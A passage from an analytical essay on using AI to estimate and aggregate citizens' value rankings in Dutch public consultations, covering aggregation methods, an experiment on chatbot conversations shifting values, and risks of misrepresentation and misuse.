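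A stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes. But a model that reproduced the annotators' labels perfectly would also reproduce their misreadings, and only the participants could point these out. Yeste and Rosso discourage using value detection to profile individuals. A value ranking for each citizen is such a profile, so it is even more important that citizens have a chance to correct it.

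### How questions may change values

Talking with participants about their values may also change those values. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this with 200 adults in the United States. Each participant wrote advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner does not want to live. After each one, they filled in part of a standard questionnaire about their own values.

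Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of the participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

Compared with the readers, people in all three conversation groups shifted towards personal interests and away from social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), mainly because they gave higher priority to personal success and status. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had disappeared.

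A disambiguation question would be much shorter than these conversations, and it would concern a choice the participant had already made. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time spent thinking. So it does not show whether checking a label would shift anyone's ranking of the five energy values, or in which direction. Still, a disambiguation question has to name values, which the models in the experiment did not do. In an illustration in the 2022 paper, the AI agent asks a leading question: it tells a user that privacy matters more to her than social recognition, and then asks whether that is correct.

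Even a brief shift could matter, because the system would record the ranking at that moment. Rahman and colleagues warn that a value profile collected right after a conversation with an AI may partly reflect that conversation.

Liscio and colleagues hope that disambiguation will encourage self-reflection and change some people's minds. They cite research by Lim and colleagues (2019) in which reflecting on values raised chronically ill people's awareness and changed their perspectives. Encouraging reflection is a reasonable goal for a consultation, since a resident who notices that her points and her reasons conflict may want to reconsider both. But a changed ranking could mean that the first estimate was wrong, that she has reconsidered, or that the exchange swayed her only briefly.

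Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the interaction or again after a delay. A municipality could do both by keeping the original estimate and asking participants some days later whether they still agree with the revised one.

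## Using estimated value preferences in policy-making

Policy-makers could use value rankings to see where supporters of the same option are likely to disagree later. In the energy consultation, someone who wants to spare the rest of the countryside and someone who wants cheap electricity might each give 40 points to large-scale generation in a few places. If the cheapest site is in open farmland, they will want different things, but the municipality could not predict this from the points alone.

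Among the 600 participants whose COVID-19 arguments the annotators counted, 123 supported allowing contact with direct family because it would improve people's well-being, and 41 because people were already breaking the rule against it. A government could respond to the 41 by enforcing the rule more strictly, but that would make things worse for the 123 who were concerned about well-being.

Rankings would be even more useful if they also applied to the next decision. Researchers could check this by estimating the same residents' rankings again in a later consultation.

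Liscio and colleagues want to produce a ranking of values for each person and one for the group. They intend these rankings to support people's reflection and deliberation, and to guide AI agents. Policy-makers would mainly receive the group ranking.

### Merging many rankings into one

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the ranking that is closest to everyone's and let the decision-maker choose what "closest" means. Person i puts value j at position R_i(j), where 1 is the most important. The consensus puts it at R_S(j), which can be a fraction. The method finds the consensus positions that minimise

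U_p = [ Σ_i Σ_j w_i |R_i(j) − R_S(j)|^p ]^(1/p)

Here w_i is the weight of person i, and p is a number from 1 upwards that determines how heavily large gaps count. One gap of four positions counts as much as four gaps of one position when p = 1, and as much as sixteen when p = 2. When p = ∞, only the largest gap matters.

If everyone has equal weight, the consensus position of a value is the median of people's positions at p = 1, the mean at p = 2, and the midpoint between the two most extreme positions at p = ∞. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement and so favours the majority. They call p = ∞ egalitarian, because it protects whoever is farthest from the consensus.

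Suppose five residents rank the five energy values. Three put nature first and cost-effectiveness second. The fourth puts cost-effectiveness first and nature second, and the fifth puts cost-effectiveness first and nature last. Working out the consensus for each value separately gives:

| p | Position of nature | Position of cost-effectiveness | Ranks higher | Largest gap on nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
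| 1 | 1 | 2 | Nature | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | Cost-effectiveness | 3 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 1.55 | Cost-effectiveness | 2.55 |
| ∞ | 3 | 1.5 | Cost-effectiveness | 2 |

At p = 1 the result follows the majority, whether the fifth resident ranks nature third or last. At p = 2 her low ranking of nature reverses the order. At p = ∞ the three residents who agree have no more influence than one of them would have alone.

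A high p protects the person farthest from the consensus, who need not be badly off in any other way. The rankings are estimates, so this person may appear farthest only because an annotator misread their motivation, in which case a high p would give the most influence to the worst error.

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to 795 participants in the energy consultation, all with equal weight:

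| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

They treat differences of up to 0.05 as ties. Every p they report between 2 and 10 gives the same ranking, with cost-effectiveness first, nature second and the other three values tied. At p = ∞ all five values tie, so a municipality can't use the result to prioritise them. Most large consultations would probably also end in a complete tie at p = ∞, because a value's midpoint is 3 whenever at least one person ranks it first and another ranks it last. Using p = ∞ reduces the largest gap from three positions to two but increases the average gap by about 8%.

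The choice of p therefore matters less here than how the researchers estimated the individual rankings. Cost-effectiveness starts with an advantage because the value-option matrix links it to every option. *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation* (Itten and Mouter, 2022) reports, from a manual analysis of the same consultation, that the landscape was the most important value overall. A council using the consensus ranking would have seen a different result.

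In other data, p can change the outcome. Lera-Leri and colleagues also merged the values of 34 European countries, weighted by population. Permissiveness ranked above religiosity at p = 1 and p = 2, but below it from p = 3 upwards. The population weights matter less as p rises and have no effect at p = ∞.

The same method merges the participants' value-option matrices, but the results at the extremes are even less useful. At p = 1 the consensus matrix contains only zeros, because no value was relevant to any one option for more than half of the participants. At p = ∞ every cell is 0.5. The average, at p = 2, is more informative, with leadership relevant to the municipal option for 45.2% of people. But this matrix implies an average of only about 2.8 ones per person, while the combined method leaves 15.71. The matrices that Lera-Leri and colleagues merged therefore seem to record what people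 mentioned, although the paper presents them as the combined method's estimates.

They advise decision-makers to plot how the consensus changes with p on their own data before choosing p. In the energy data, p = 3 lies about midway between the two extremes, and rankings above p = 13 are practically the same as at p = ∞. Plotting first makes technical sense because these thresholds differ between datasets. But it also lets an official see which values rank highest before choosing p, which could raise the suspicion that the official picked p to get a preferred ranking. A council could avoid that suspicion by fixing p in advance or by publishing the results for several choices of p.

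### Several agreements instead of one

A single consensus may not represent anyone well. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, therefore sort people into groups and find an agreement for each. A software agent represents each citizen. It holds the citizen's value-option matrix, a set of weights for the values, and two tolerances, which limit how far a group's matrix and weights may differ from the citizen's own. The procedure runs as follows:

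1. Two agents form a link if their matrices and weights are close enough for the less tolerant of the two.
2. Each agent moves towards the agents it is linked to, while a second pull draws it back to its citizen's original position. This second pull is stronger for values that matter more to the citizen.
3. Agents drop links to those that are now too far away and form links with any that have come close enough.
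4. The cycle repeats until every linked group has settled on one matrix and one set of weights.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the 876 participants who had written motivations. Nobody had asked them how much they would concede, so the researchers set the same tolerances for everyone, based on the distances between participants. With the tolerance at the first quartile of those distances, the method produced 45 groups, many with a single member. It produced eight groups at the median, three at the third quartile and one at the maximum.

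They prefer the eight groups, whose agreements fit their members better than a single consensus did. Smaller groups of similar people are easier to satisfy, so some improvement was inevitable. The more interesting result is how much the groups differ. When the researchers used each group's agreement to rank the six policy options, becoming a major energy supplier came first in one group and last in another.

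A municipality would need to know how large the groups are before acting on this, but the paper lists the eight rankings without group sizes. It also doesn't compare the rankings with the points that the members gave, which would be an easy check. People who wrote little have similar matrices, so some may share a group because the researchers know little about them.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could offer different policies in different areas if the groups cluster geographically. They also suggest targeted marketing or electoral campaigns. Such campaigns would be a troubling use of answers people gave to help their municipality choose an energy policy.

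### What officials did with the results

The organisers of the energy consultation combined it with two citizens' panels. According to Itten and Mouter, experts and moderators helped the 45 residents who drafted the options in March 2020, and the residents came up with the storage option, which the municipality had not considered. After the online consultation, a citizens' forum of 12 participants met three times to interpret the results and write recommendations. The forum also received "value maps" for the options, based on the consultation.

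The municipal council unanimously adopted the forum's recommendations in September 2020 and used them in its regional energy strategy. It decided against more wind turbines in the IJsselmeer, a large lake and nature reserve. The municipality also decided to buy part of an existing wind farm from the energy company Vattenfall, so that some of the benefits would return to the community.

Fairness was central to that purchase. The forum had recommended a fair distribution of costs and benefits, but fairness is not among the five values that Liscio and colleagues ranked. One organiser also said the forum brought out the Frisian idea of community, which participants had hardly mentioned in their texts and an analyst might have missed. A value ranking could have informed the forum's discussion but would have been a poor replacement for it.

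Officials were enthusiastic. The alderman (a member of the municipal executive) said that resistance to wind projects had died down, and a civil servant said the results had strengthened the municipality's position in negotiations with the province. However, Itten and Mouter interviewed only six people, all of whom had taken part in or worked on the process, and have no evidence from residents who did not take part. In *Combining online and offline participatory processes for local policymaking*, Mouter, Turkenburg and colleagues (2025) found that policy-makers in three Dutch cases gave more weight to a combined process than to a panel or an online consultation alone. Governments still varied in how far they carried out the recommendations.

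The effect of the COVID-19 consultation is harder to trace. Mouter and colleagues gave the health ministry and the national public health institute draft results on 4 May 2020 and final results on 6 May. Also on 6 May, the government decided to begin relaxing the rules for contact professions, which was the participants' favourite option. The researchers do not know whether their results influenced the decision, and they had no contact with parliament. Among participants, 69% wanted experts' advice to outweigh that of citizens, while 5% wanted the reverse.

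Neither the accounts of these consultations nor the papers on the ranking methods mention a government that has used estimated value rankings. The Súdwest-Fryslân council could not have used them, since it voted about two years before Siebert and colleagues first published the methods.

Governments do use AI for simpler analysis of citizens' texts. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income democracies, draws on 50 cases from 22 countries in *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*. The council in Cambridge, United Kingdom, used an AI tool to analyse residents' comments on neighbourhood design and estimated that it roughly halved the usual time. France used another to group contributions to its 2019 national debate, which drew 1.9 million online submissions. These tools sort and summarise opinions but do not rank each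 person's values. Most of the 50 cases were pilots or one-off projects, according to the OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation*.

### Whose values the rankings represent

People chose whether to join the energy consultation, and some groups were underrepresented. Only 26% of participants were women. Highly educated people made up 62% of participants but 26% of the municipality's population, while people with little formal education made up 5% of participants but 30% of the population. Itten and Mouter report that reweighting the answers by gender, age and education changed average points by at most two percentage points. The council accepted the results as representative.

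Reweighting only partly corrects for uneven participation. To raise a group's share from 5% to 30%, each member has to count about six times, and those who joined may still differ from similar people who didn't. The COVID-19 consultation shows how much it can matter who takes part. In the panel drawn to match the population, 20% recommended reopening hospitality and 45% opposed it, while in the version open to everyone, supporters outnumbered opponents.

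The value rankings add a second filter, because they depend on what people write. Lera-Leri and colleagues included 795 of the 1,376 participants and do not explain why they left out some of the 876 who wrote motivations. They also gave everyone a weight of 1, so they did not correct for who took part. Participants who wrote only a few words count as much as the rest, but their rankings depend more on the starting matrix than on what they wrote. If people with less education write less, the rankings will represent them worst even after reweighting.

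Letting people give spoken answers would help. In a case the OECD describes, the Swiss city of Lugano used an AI tool to transcribe and analyse about 2,500 spoken contributions on self-driving vehicles. Language could remain a barrier, since AI systems perform worse in languages with little training data. In Súdwest-Fryslân, that could affect anyone who answers in Frisian.

Another objection is that an AI agent may speak for citizens. The OECD warns that governments might substitute simulated citizens for consultation. The hybrid participatory system guards against this by having participants check their own estimates. This safeguard is weaker if officials keep the rankings and apply them to later decisions without consulting the people concerned again. In the decentralised method, the agents make concessions on citizens' behalf, so citizens would at least have to set the tolerances themselves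 and be able to reject the result.

Officials might also use inferred values to argue against people's stated choices. Residents gave the market option few points, but cost-effectiveness tops most of the consensus rankings. An alderman who favoured the market could argue that residents' deeper values supported it. The OECD notes that people tend to accept AI output as neutral, which would make such an argument harder to challenge. Dutch citizens have particular reason to be cautious, because a skewed algorithm led their government to wrongly accuse 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud.

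Liscio and colleagues could fairly reply that ordinary results are open to the same abuse. One organiser of the energy consultation said that its results alone left "too much room for cherry picking politically", which was why citizens interpreted them. This would also suit value rankings. A forum could receive the rankings with the points and the original texts, and ask residents about any conflict before the council acts on it.
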